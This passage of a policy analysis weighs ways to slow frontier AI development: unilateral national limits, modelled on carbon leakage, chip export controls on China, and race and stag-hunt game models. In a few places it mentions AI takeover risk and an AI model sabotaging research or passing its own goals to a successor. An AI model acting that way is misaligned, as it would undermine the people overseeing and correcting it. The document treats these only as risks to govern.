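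Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical example. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to stop nuclear weapons technology from spreading, but states without the weapons objected to a permanent division between themselves and the states that had them. The final text, which the UN General Assembly approved in 1968, promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have them. Security guarantees from allies explain part of this gap. Some studies find that states receiving civilian assistance were more likely to pursue weapons.

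The treaty could at least separate reactors from bombs, but in AI the knowledge that improves an ordinary product may also bring a developer closer to the most dangerous systems. In Stafford and Trager's model, the same stock of knowledge leads to both. The bargain also restrains only the follower, while the leader continues its research. With several developers near the frontier, a leader would need a separate deal with each, and a gap that suits one follower may be too small or too large for another.

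## One country slows its own developers

A national government can set the same limit on how fast every developer in its territory advances AI. This would end the race among them, but developers in other countries could continue as before. Environmental economists have studied a similar problem for decades, in which one country cuts its pollution and others decide how to respond.

### When one country cuts carbon alone

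Suppose two identical countries emit carbon dioxide that harms both. If a country has already cut q million tonnes, cutting another million costs it q and is worth 120 − Q to each country, where Q is the two countries' total cut in millions of tonnes. Each country counts only its own benefit, so it stops when q = 120 − Q. Both cut 40 million tonnes, for a total of 80 million. If they also counted each other's benefit, they would cut 48 million each.

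Now one country raises its cut to 60 million tonnes. That leaves less damage to prevent, so further cuts are worth less to the other country, and it reduces its own cut to 30 million. The total is 90 million. The first country cut another 20 million tonnes and the second undid 10 million of them, so leakage is 50 percent.

Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, analysed countries that react to each other like this. According to Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, Hoel found that total emissions at best fall by less than the country's own cut, and at worst rise. He concluded that it "might not be particularly sensible" for environmental groups to push their government to act alone. Emissions also shift to other countries through markets. Gerlagh and Kuik (2014), in *Spill or leak?*, name two ways this happens. Companies that emit a lot move abroad, and when one country burns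 less fuel, the price drops and others burn more.

A government can try to reduce foreign pollution through trade policy. Markusen (1975), in *International externalities and optimal tax structures*, worked out the best taxes for a country harmed by its trading partner's production. He also considered a government that can use only one tax to correct several distortions. The best tax to use then typically depends on which good the country imports and which it exports.

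The modern version is a border tax on the carbon emitted in making imported goods. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) estimates that the best possible border taxes would cut global emissions by only another 1.3 percent, about 3.4 percent of the further cut that globally optimal carbon pricing could achieve. Border taxes are based on the average emissions of an industry in a country, so a foreign company gains nothing by becoming cleaner. They also don't cover goods that never cross a border, and they lower fuel prices in countries without a carbon tax.

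Trade measures work much better as a threat. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club, whose members adopt a minimum carbon price, trade freely with each other and penalise non-members. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour find that if the European Union and the United States founded one, every country would join at a price of up to $53 a tonne, and emissions would fall by 18.6 percent. With China as a third founder, the price could rise to $89 and the reduction to 28 percent, about two thirds of the achievable reduction. The penalties make governments tax their own polluters, which border taxes can't do. A similar club for AI would need something that outsiders want and members can withhold, such as advanced chips.

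Brandt gives a more hopeful account of acting alone. If one country privately learns that cutting emissions is cheap, and costs are similar everywhere, a large cut can convince others that it is cheap for them too. But the country that moves first is likely to be the one that expects the strongest response from others, so it will probably be disappointed. A government with access to its developers' internal tests might likewise know more about the danger of AI than foreign governments do. Slowing its own industry would be a fairly convincing way to communicate this because it would be costly.

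### Why slowing the leader may also slow its followers

Leakage can be negative if knowledge spreads. Golombek and Hoel show in *Unilateral Emission Reductions and Cross-Country Technology Spillovers* that when clean technology can spread between countries, cutting emissions in one country does not necessarily raise them elsewhere. In Gerlagh and Kuik's simulations, moderate spillovers are enough to make leakage negative, because a carbon policy leads to energy-saving inventions that other countries then use.

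Followers learn from the leader how to build more capable models. They read its published research, train their own models on its models' answers (a method called distillation), and may steal its algorithms or weights. If the leader slows down, they have less to copy.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, extends the takeoff model to a leading country and a follower. The follower's speed is

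a + δG

where a is the speed of its own research, G is the gap in capability, and δ is the fraction of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. If the leader halts and a stays constant, the follower catches up after T months, where

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Leakage can be calculated by measuring capability in months of progress at the leader's full speed. Suppose the follower is six months behind and has been keeping pace, with 80 percent of its progress coming from the leader. Then a is 0.2, δ is about 0.13, and the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. It closes half of the gap in less than four months but needs more than eight for the other half, because there is less and less to copy. By then, the leader has lost 12 months of progress and the follower has lost six, so leakage is −50 percent.

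This assumes that the follower does not invest more in response, but a government that saw its rival stop might decide that it could now win the race. To close the gap in six months, as it would have at its old pace, the follower in the example would have to more than triple the speed of its own research. Under Gan's assumption that speed grows with the square root of compute, that would take roughly ten times the research compute. Leakage could therefore still turn positive, but only if the follower spent heavily.

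Nobody has measured how much Chinese developers depend on American ones. Gan infers a share of 81 percent from two judgments in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026): that American developers lead by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped. In the simple formula, a catch-up time of 12 months implies a share of 94 percent if the lead is four months and 58 percent if it is eight. If Chinese developers learned nothing from American ones and kept pace through their own research, a six-month lead would last only six months.

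### Four proposals for the United States

The AI Futures Project proposes four ways for the American government to slow the country's AI developers. It drafted them in about a week and calls them tentative. The government would start with the simplest and move towards the more demanding, choosing either compute minimums or a limit on the age of models. The group is confident that strict limits should apply by the time AI fully automates coding, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Its members disagree about whether strict limits would already be worthwhile, but all want the government to try moderate ones now.

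A temporary pause would forbid developers to improve their frontier models, including internal ones. The government could enforce it by requiring them to spend all their compute on serving outside customers, which would leave none for training. A developer could prepare by generating training data to use after the pause, and its staff could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently. The pause would also stop safety research that needs a lot of compute. The AI Futures Project would like to exempt such research but doubts that a regulator could easily distinguish it from capability research. It therefore regards the pause as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume.

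Compute minimums would allow some training. Developers would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute for outside customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive access to the developers would check how they used their chips. Developers would have to publish the results and most of the code from the safety research, so a developer that used this compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would therefore not have to judge what counts as safety research.

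A developer could get around the minimums by serving a model to another company, which would use it to generate training data and sell the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore stop developers from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. It is less sure how to handle publication. If developers had to publish everything, they might keep their production code out of safety experiments, making the results less informative about their real models. The project suggests starting with a safety minimum of about 5 percent, letting auditors approve exceptions, and raising the minimum once the research seems to help safety without helping capability too much. It also warns that most of the extra time from fixed percentages comes early, when models are less dangerous.

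A minimum age for models would let developers use AI in their research only if it finished training at least about nine months earlier. This would weaken the feedback loop in which each new model speeds up work on the next. It would also delay when a model could sabotage research or pass its own goals to its successor. The rule would restrict developers more the faster AI progressed. If progress were slow, a nine-month-old model would be almost up to date, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might accept the rule.

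To enforce an age limit, auditors would have to look at what each model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. Ideally they would exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but developers could disguise other work as one of these. The AI Futures Project would drop the exemptions if they proved too complicated or too easy to abuse. It says it has not examined this proposal as thoroughly as the others.

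Its preferred long-term policy is a cap on assessed risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how likely each developer is to cause an existential catastrophe over a coming period. The government would average these estimates and enforce a limit on the result, such as 1 percent a month. A developer could meet the limit by slowing down, but also by withdrawing a misaligned model, monitoring its systems more closely or choosing a less efficient design that people can understand better.

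The cap has the most weaknesses of the four. Developers would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked, since bias would be hard to prove. There may not be enough competent assessors. One outside assessment by METR, for example, gives no numerical estimates of risk. A monthly limit also gives developers little reason to do safety research whose benefits come only years later.

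Gan's baseline takes its drop in risk from 75 to around 40 percent from this proposal, where the AI Futures Project gives both figures only "for the sake of example". The risk is that of an irreversible AI takeover, and the group judges that the United States could achieve the drop while staying ahead of China. It converts the 40 percent into an average limit of roughly 1 percent a month for each of three developers. Over 18 months, these risks add up to about 42 percent. But the cap is supposed to slow developers down, and if the period stretched to 30 months, the same monthly risk would add up to about 60 percent. Keeping the total near 40 percent would then require a limit of about 0.6 percent a month.

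### How much time a lead provides

A leader that slows down can stay ahead if it still moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the earlier example, a leader that dropped to half speed would see its lead shrink from six months towards a little over two, but the follower would never overtake it. If the leader later halted, the follower could close that smaller lead in just under seven months, instead of the 12 it would need to close the full six-month lead. At a tenth of full speed, the leader would lose its lead after about 16 months.

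In Gan's full model, where progress accelerates, the leader needs a research share of about 0.86 percent to stay ahead indefinitely. The common rule described earlier set the share at 0.06 percent, which would let a foreign rival overtake the leader after about 13.6 months. The speed that would suit a country's developers if they had no foreign rivals is therefore too slow to keep them ahead of one.

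The time available also shrinks as compute grows. If both countries paused development, the gap between them would stay the same, but a follower that later resumed would have more chips and could close the gap faster. The table gives Gan's catch-up times for a follower that starts six months behind.

| Follower's progress that comes from the leader | Leader halts now | After both stand still for 12 months | After both stand still for 24 months |
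|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months |
| 61% | 9.1 months | 5.9 months | 3.6 months |
| 41% | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 2.6 months |
| None | 6.0 months | 3.3 months | 1.7 months |
| None, and compute equal to the leader's | 4.4 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |

A government that has measured only the capability gap could thus misjudge its margin by a factor of two or more. It would also need to know how its rival makes progress and how fast the rival's compute is growing. In the model, compute in both countries doubles every six months, so tighter limits on the follower's chip supply would give the leader more time.

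### How the four proposals fare against a racing follower

The follower's models can also cause a catastrophe. Gan simulates several domestic rules, assuming that the follower races at full speed and learns about safety half as fast as the leader normally does. The results depend on whether the first country to complete the takeoff period can protect everyone from the other's models. If it can, the danger ends then. Otherwise, the danger continues until both countries have finished.

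| Rule for the leading country | Catastrophe probability if the danger ends with the first to finish | If both countries run to the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| 12-month pause, research compute moved to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Compute minimums, with 5% for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Limit on the age of models used for research | 87% | 97% |
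| Monthly cap on risk | 97% | 99% |

If nobody else were racing, the age limit and the risk cap would lower the catastrophe probability from 75 percent to 68 and 65 percent respectively. With a racing follower, both rules raise it under the first assumption. They slow the leader mainly towards the end, when models are most capable and each month is most dangerous, and the follower then nearly catches up with dangerous models of its own. Under the cap, the follower's models contribute 47 percentage points of the risk, up from 13 without any rule. This is a second-best result in the strict sense, since a rule that would help if the country were alone becomes harmful when another country isn't bound by it.

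The AI Futures Project takes nearly the opposite view on timing and most wants to slow down late, partly because more capable AI could then help with safety research, a benefit Gan's baseline omits. Gan's simulated cap is also rigid, while the AI Futures Project would relax the limit if China sped up. Gan's 97 percent is therefore better evidence against a cap that ignores foreign progress than against risk caps in general.

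The effect of a pause depends heavily on safety work. A 12-month pause lowers the probability to 29 percent if research compute is moved into safety, but only to 71 percent if all of that compute goes to customers. The AI Futures Project's simplest version of a pause is closer to the second policy. Even the first achieves little if the follower later completes its own takeoff period.

### Would China win?

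The most common objection to a domestic slowdown is that it would hand the lead to China. President Trump's administration took this position early. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that Trump dismissed AI safeguards as threats to "American technological leadership". At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that authoritarian regimes were using AI to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. The following month, OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google also urged the government to consider global competition.

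By September 2026, several developers' leaders had come to support a slower pace, although they did not offer to accept one while China raced. Trump has not changed his position. On the day he signed the voluntary White House Accord, he vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026).

Abiri argues that the administration's policy gives up safety for an advantage that won't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months, according to figures from early 2025, which are too old to describe the current gap. On the capability index quoted earlier, the best open-weight model, which is Chinese, was about 12 points behind the best American model in September 2026. The two comparisons use different tests, so they don't establish that the gap has widened, but both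 suggest that Chinese developers are still behind and close enough to matter.

A short American lead can support arguments for or against a slowdown. It means that rushing secures only a brief advantage, as Abiri says, but also that the United States could not slow down for long without losing its lead. The reason Chinese developers stay close matters more. An American slowdown would slow them too if they mostly copy American work, but it would let them pull ahead if they mostly rely on their own research.

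The AI Futures Project believes that much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. It also thinks that American companies are far from able to keep state-backed spies out, so if the United States raced to superhuman AI, China could steal the result soon after, leaving the United States with only a very short lead. Suppose that China could steal any new American model within a month. A six-month research lead would then amount to one month. In the earlier example, a leader that halved its speed but stopped the theft would keep a lead of a little over two months, which is more than it would have if it raced.

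Security also helps in Gan's simulations. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader raises the follower's catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, so the leader can pause for about 15 months without losing its lead. If the danger ends when the first country finishes, the longer pause and the slower follower together reduce the probability of catastrophe from 29 to 18 percent.

Karnofsky estimates that security could take Anthropic years to achieve. But the AI Futures Project estimates that an American slowdown that depends on the lead over China can last about a year at most. Its argument therefore works only if developers can make theft much harder within that year, though they need not make it impossible.

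Some of the proposals could also make copying easier. A company that distils a model can pose as an ordinary customer, and compute minimums push developers to serve more customers. Foreign developers could read the published safety research, including any capability findings in it. The AI Futures Project limits the publication rule to safety research partly because it does not want the United States to publish everything while other countries keep their findings secret. An age limit would encourage developers to release a model before they could use it for their own research, so outsiders could learn from it sooner.

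If China came close to taking the lead, the United States could speed up again. The AI Futures Project relies on this as a safeguard, but it works only if the government notices in time, and Chinese developers may keep their strongest models internal, as American ones do. A government that waited until its lead was almost gone would also have to race at the most dangerous stage, with a rival close behind.

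Advocates of a worldwide halt also doubt that one country could stop by itself for long. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, write that a halt in the United States alone might be the easiest first step, since it needs no foreign consent. They would have the United States use its lead to negotiate an international halt, and they expect its sacrifice to show other countries that it takes the danger seriously. But they do not expect a domestic halt to remain stable, because other countries would eventually build dangerous systems of their own. If the American lead turned out to be small, they would want China to join even a short pause.

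## Restricting a rival country's access to chips

No American law limits how fast American developers may advance, but since October 2022 the United States has tried to slow Chinese developers by restricting the chips they can buy and the equipment Chinese factories can use to make their own. These export controls are the main existing policy that holds back some developers but not others. They could make AI safer by widening the American lead, but only if American developers use that lead to be more careful and Chinese developers do not respond by taking more risks.

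### Four years of controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls. Its first broad rule, of October 7, 2022, covered advanced chips, computers that contain them and some chipmaking equipment (BIS, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). BIS tightened it a year later with two more rules, including the one cited here. It said the 2023 rules would restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make those "critical for military advantage".

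In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended American control over goods made abroad and covered high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips rely on. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the changes aim to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry.

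The Biden administration issued two more rules in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. The AI Diffusion Rule would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled exports of some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

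In December 2025, President Trump loosened the controls, saying that Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that under the rule that followed in January, BIS would judge each application on its merits rather than presume refusal. The rule also capped shipments to China and Macau at half the quantity shipped to American customers for domestic use, and required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips.

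### Many licences, few deliveries

BIS then approved far more chips than China received. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that congressional records list the approvals as "Approved, not shipped". Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* gives the other figures, which come from Nvidia and Reuters.

| Stage | Quantity |
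|---|---|
| Approved by BIS, December 2025 to May 2026 | More than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips |
| In Hong Kong awaiting entry to mainland China, November 2026 | About 600,000 H200 chips |
| Obtained by several large Chinese internet companies | About 10,000 H200 chips each |
| Nvidia's licensed sales to China, quarter ending October 25, 2026 | $2.4 billion |

Most of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong cannot be part of that quarter's $2.4 billion in sales, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, far less than an H200 costs.

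The chips were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, hoping to reduce China's dependence on American technology. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible. On November 17, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. For much of 2026, then, the Chinese government restricted H200 supply more tightly than the American government did.

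Chinese companies seem to have wanted the chips more than their government did. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that by May BIS had permitted four of them to buy 272,000 chips. Tencent could buy 150,000 of these, although in January 2025 the Pentagon had put it on a list of companies linked to China's military.

The United States tightened its controls again the same week Nvidia confirmed the halt. Chinese companies had been able to rent American chips in other countries' data centres, though it was unclear whether this was legal. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had once advised that its rules did not cover the service of providing computing power. Under a rule in force since November 19, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data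 centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule as well.

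### How a wider lead could lower the risk

If China will not agree to slow down, controls might still reduce the danger by making the race less close. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer a way to examine this. Their model adds luck to Armstrong and colleagues' race, in which the leader's safety rises with its lead. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, state 1 wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

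The number m measures how decisive the race is. If m is close to zero, the winner is determined almost by chance, while if m is very large, even the slightest advantage determines who wins. As before, the winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster.

When two states with equal capabilities know where they stand, each chooses a safety level of 2/(m × enmity), up to a maximum of 1. Their equations give these results for a fairly decisive race (m = 10) with an enmity of 0.5:

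| Lead in capability | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 51% |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 29% |

A wider lead makes both states more careful. The leader can take more precautions without being overtaken, and the follower has less to gain from cutting its precautions. Chip controls would have this effect if they lowered Chinese capability and both governments could see the gap.

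When states keep their capabilities secret, one that knows its own capability is low takes more risk because it cannot see that its rival is out of reach. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the 1950s missile race as an example. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal without offering evidence, and the US Air Force came to believe that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly instead of giving up, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union had four. Controls that leave China behind while American developers hide their best models could create a similar situation, in which China knows it is short of chips but has to guess how far behind it is.

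The race in the model also becomes more dangerous if the loser's precautions matter, because each state then receives less of the benefit of its own care. In the main version, only the winner can cause a disaster. In a second version, both states' precautions count equally. If enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows any capabilities, each chooses only 55 percent as much safety as in the main version, unless it was already at the maximum. The second version is closer to AI, where a follower's models could also cause a catastrophe.

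A second argument for controls is that they give the country imposing them more time for a later slowdown of its own. In the earlier example based on Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, because it gets 80 percent of its progress from the leader. Halving the follower's research compute would slow its own research by about 29 percent and extend the 12 months to about 14. With the same cut, a follower that learned nothing from the leader would need 8.5 months instead of six. Two extra months are useful, but they are a small gain for such a large cut. The gain could be larger, since distilling a rival's models also takes chips.

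### Whether the leader slows down

Risk falls in the table only because the leader uses its lead to choose a higher level of safety. If a leader with an advantage of 0.4 instead kept its safety at 0.40, the level it would choose in an even race, its chance of winning would rise to about 95 percent, but the risk of disaster would stay at 60 percent. Controls would then change who is likely to win without making the result safer.

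Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's account of the Manhattan Project, which continued to take unnecessary risks after it was apparent that Germany would lose the war. This suggests that a programme built for speed may not slow down when the reason for hurrying disappears, though one wartime project proves little about AI.

Current American policy also gives little reason to expect restraint. BIS justifies the controls on grounds of military advantage and national security, and Trump has vowed never to "stifle" AI at home. *Against racing to AGI* defines racing as giving priority to slowing competitors and to avoiding anything that slows one's own developers. Chip controls therefore suit a government that wants to win quickly just as well as one that wants time for safety. The case for them as a second-best policy depends on a further measure, such as a domestic limit on AI development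 that takes effect once the lead is long enough.

### When a follower gambles

A follower might also use a dangerous system early because it has no other chance of winning. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models this choice. Two states learn about a technology in three stages, and each state has a fixed probability of moving up a stage in each period. At any point a state can deploy what it has or wait. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also to cause a disaster. A state that understands the technology better can deploy an equally powerful version more safely. At the third stage, the technology is perfectly safe and certain to win. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by a smaller amount, called the enmity.

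Suppose the leader is at the second stage and the follower at the first. The odds below use the values from one of the paper's examples, plus an assumed 14 percent chance that an attempt with the weaker version ends the race.

| Who deploys the weaker version | Disaster | Win | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state at the first stage | 11% | 3% | 86% |
| A state at the second stage | 1% | 13% | 86% |

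If the follower deploys, it is nearly four times as likely to end in disaster as in a win, but the leader is also deploying, so a follower that waits will probably lose. If each state has a 1 percent chance per period of moving up a stage, the model's equations imply that the follower deploys once enmity exceeds about 0.79. At an enmity of 0.6 it waits, and the overall risk of disaster is about 7 percent whether it is behind or level. At 0.9 it deploys while behind, and the risk is about 41 percent. If it caught up, it could use the same version far more safely, and the risk would fall to 7 percent.

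A follower that is much further behind is less dangerous, because its technology is too weak to be worth deploying. When enmity is high, a moderate gap can therefore be worse than a very large gap or none. The three researchers write that other countries might make the world safer by helping the follower catch up or the leader get further ahead. They warn against reading this as general advice, and suggest that reducing enmity or discouraging both states from deploying may work better.

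Their model reaches a different conclusion from that of Emery-Xu and colleagues because it lets the follower act before the leader is ready. In the Emery-Xu model, both states finish the race at the same time, and cutting corners only changes the odds. Which model is more realistic depends on whether a second-rate AI system could give a state a decisive advantage. If it could, controls that leave China with systems slightly worse than American ones could be more dangerous than controls that leave it with much worse systems, and nobody knows which the chip rules achieve.

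The second model also fits chip controls imperfectly, because it assumes that both states learn at the same rate, while controls are meant to slow only one. The analysis covers only the safest equilibrium, so the risks it reports are best cases.

Shared safety research can raise the overall risk of disaster, which is a problem for proposals to combine it with chip controls. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster, and neither ever does if the chance is above about 20 percent. Research that lowered the chance from 25 to 15 percent would therefore increase the overall risk, because both states would start deploying a version they had previously held back. Larger safety improvements would lower it again.

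There is no good evidence that the controls have made Chinese developers more reckless. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, notes that some Chinese models lacked guardrails against helping with weapons, but that may have nothing to do with chips. The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek an F for safety, but gave the same grade to xAI, an American company with access to Nvidia's best hardware.

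### A Chinese supply of chips

Controls also give China a reason to make its own chips. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake, but Beijing's decision to block H200 chips that Chinese companies had ordered supports part of his argument. The government apparently accepted a shortage now to build a domestic industry later.

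Selling more chips might not have prevented China's push for independence from American suppliers. China turned the H200s away after the United States had agreed to sell them, so it evidently wanted independence even when American chips were available. The reason may be that the United States had cut off the supply before and could do so again. In that case, loosening the controls could not undo the distrust that the first ones had created.

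The controls' effect on safety depends heavily on timing. If the most dangerous period of AI development comes before Chinese factories can match American chips, the controls may slow China during that period. If it comes later, the United States will have used up its leverage too early. Limits on chipmaking equipment are meant to delay Chinese substitutes, so they are a necessary addition to the limits on chips, but they also give China another reason to build its own equipment.

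### The dispute over the controls

Supporters believe a lack of compute is the main thing holding Chinese developers back. In March 2025, Anthropic urged the American government to keep strict controls on chip exports to China. Two months later, its co-founder Jack Clark said people had exaggerated DeepSeek's abilities, but that with unlimited compute it "might become a closer competitor". Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so it also has a commercial reason to support the controls.

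Other supporters want looser restrictions. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the H200 sales in January 2026, arguing that controlled exports would strengthen American technology. Members of Congress have pressed for tougher rules, and the licensing records gave them new arguments.

The Chinese government sees the controls as an attack on its development. After the rule on remote access, its Ministry of Commerce promised unspecified "countermeasures" to protect national sovereignty and security, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). China responded to earlier controls by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths, which Western carmakers and other manufacturers need.

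*A Costly Illusion of Control* argues more broadly that the controls intensify the race. They signal to China that the United States expects the first country with AGI to dominate the other and intends to get there first. Each government then has reason to fear the other's progress and might consider attacking its data centres. The essay warns that China might also act against Taiwan, which makes the most advanced AI chips, if it thought American companies were close to AGI. It adds that no worldwide safety rules can work without China, and that the controls make China less likely to take part.

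These dangers are plausible, but the essay argues that they exist without measuring them. Some of the fear would exist anyway, since Chinese officials can read what American executives write about winning. Controls could also make a war over Taiwan less attractive by pushing China to build a chip supply that does not depend on the island. The criticism is most persuasive when controls come with open talk of victory and offer China nothing in return for restraint.

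### What would have happened without them

Each available measure of the controls' effect misses something important:

- **Compute.** Licences show what companies may buy, not what they have. Even a full count of chips in China would omit the ones that Chinese companies rent abroad.
- **Smuggling.** BIS says the five countries in its latest rule present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". That is a judgement about risk, not a count. Seizures are a poor guide too, because they rise when the police try harder, even if smugglers are moving fewer chips.
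- **Domestic output.** A factory's capacity overstates its production if many of its chips are faulty, and a working chip may be slower or have less memory than an American one. Beijing's refusal of the H200 could reflect confidence in Chinese chips or a willingness to go without.
- **The capability gap.** Public comparisons cover released models and depend on the test. The gap also reflects how much Chinese developers learn from American models, which chip rules do not directly limit.

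Even a perfect measurement of the gap between American and Chinese developers would not show the effect of the controls, because that also depends on how large the gap would have been without them. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind. If they would otherwise have been three months behind, the controls doubled the American lead. If they would have been eight months behind, the controls shortened it, perhaps by forcing Chinese engineers to use their chips more efficiently or by attracting government money. So neither DeepSeek's success in early 2025 nor the remaining American lead settles whether the controls work.

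Comparing periods of strict and loose controls does not reliably show whether the controls slow Chinese progress. American officials tend to tighten rules when they think China is catching up, so strict controls and rapid progress can appear together even if the controls are working. The H200 decision could have been a useful test by giving Chinese developers access to hundreds of thousands of better chips within a few months, but Beijing kept most of them out.

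## Whether a partial policy makes a fuller agreement more likely

The value of a partial policy depends partly on whether it makes a binding agreement more or less likely. In Gan's figures, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent if developers race and 47 percent under a common rule that delays them by at most 12 months. If governments have a 20 percent chance of adopting such a rule, the overall risk is 69.4 percent. A measure that lowers the racing risk by three percentage points but halves the chance of a rule raises the overall risk slightly, to 69.5 percent. A measure that adds one percentage point to the racing risk but raises the chance of a rule to 30 percent lowers the overall risk to 67.3 percent. Nobody can measure such changes in the odds, but leaving them out of an analysis amounts to assuming that they are zero.

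### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People who think an agreement is infeasible often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. A country would break an agreement even if it fully trusted its rival to comply, so the agreement needs penalties.

The main alternative is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag, but only if the other will too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman take a similar view of the AI race, which they call a trust dilemma.

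Whether the race is a stag hunt depends on how dangerous the technology is. Suppose that nothing changes if neither country builds it. A country that builds it alone gains g if all goes well and loses d in a catastrophe, which has probability p. If its rival holds back, it should hold back too when

p > g/(g + d)

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. The harm from losing the race does not appear in the formula because a rival that holds back can't win, so fear of losing is a reason to race only if the rival might race.

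In a stag hunt, each country keeps an agreement as long as it believes the other is keeping it, so inspections matter more than penalties. Fudenberg and Koh's model has the same structure in its middle region, where racing and pacing are both equilibria.

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is not in a country's own interest. They start with a prisoner's dilemma and then revise its payoffs. The table shows their first two revisions:

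| Payoff to one country | Prisoner's dilemma | After counting the dangers of a race | After doubting the winner's dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first revision reflects dangers that would remain even if developers learned to align their models, such as a preventive war or an attack on another country's nuclear forces. The second reflects doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else, because rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres.

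Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but on the numbers in the last column, a country still loses nothing by racing. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 whether or not it races. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Their case therefore also depends on the benefits they expect from cooperation and their claim that racing makes rivals more likely to race. They wrote in 2025 that no full race had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier models and researchers still moved between countries. If so, a country that started racing because it feared a race could cause one.

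### Two states choosing a moratorium

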